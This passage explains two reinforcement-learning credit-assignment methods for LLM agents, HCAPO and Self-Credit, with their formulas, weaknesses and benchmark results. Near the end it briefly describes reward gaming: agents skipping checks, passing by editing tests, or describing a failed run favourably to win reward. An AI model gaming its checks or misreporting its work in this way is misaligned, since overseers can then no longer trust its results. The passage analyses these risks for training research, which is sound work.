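If three actions have hindsight probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their ratios to the mean are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. HCAPO multiplies the final reward by each action's ratio, within set limits, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. It ignores negative corrections in successful runs, so an action with a low ratio in such a run gets no bonus but is not penalized for the low ratio.

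A 7-billion-parameter agent trained with HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld's household tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, against 77.6% and 66.1% with GRPO. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken in matching situations across runs, did almost as well as HCAPO, with 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. HCAPO's hindsight calculation took about 8% of the training time, because the model only scores existing text rather than generating more.

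A weakness of HCAPO's formula is that it favours predictable actions. In the original theory of hindsight credit, the ratio divides an action's probability after the outcome is known by its probability before. HCAPO divides by an average over the run instead. If that average is 0.6, a routine action that goes from 0.95 to 0.96 gets a ratio of 1.6 when it should get about 1, while a surprising action that goes from 0.1 to 0.5 gets 0.83 when it should get 5. HCAPO also shortened the average WebShop run from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. That is efficient if the missing steps were useless, but an agent might also learn to skip checks that rarely change the result.

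*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's own citations to determine how much credit each turn receives. When its history becomes too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites the turns containing the most important evidence. An agent could cite everything, so the program compares the citations with those from other attempts at the same task. In a successful run, a cited turn gets extra credit unless failed attempts also cite a similar turn, and it gets more if at least two successful attempts cite one. In a failed run, the penalty for a cited turn grows if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a similar turn.

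The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed collection of documents to answer difficult questions.

| Training method | 32-billion-parameter agent | 8-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% |
| Self-Credit without comparing attempts | 41.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 38.6% | 32.5% |

The test had only 83 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. For the smaller agent, random citations with the comparison did slightly better than the agent's own citations without it, so the agent's opinion of its work was useful mainly after it was corrected against real outcomes. Without the stronger penalty for turns that recur in failed attempts, the smaller agent searched too much and didn't settle on an answer.

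Both methods limit what an agent can gain by misjudging its own work, so it cannot get a failed run rewarded by describing it well. HCAPO multiplies the hindsight ratio by the final reward, which is zero for a failed run. Self-Credit can strengthen an advantage or leave it unchanged, but cannot make a negative one positive.

Because both methods depend on outcomes, neither helps when every attempt in a group fails, which is where the progress scores of Hu and colleagues are most useful. Neither method fixes a faulty goal test. If an agent passes by editing the tests, accurate credit assignment will reinforce that edit most, because it is the action that best explains the agent's success. Both methods also need the final result, so they can't give an overseer any information while the agent is still working.
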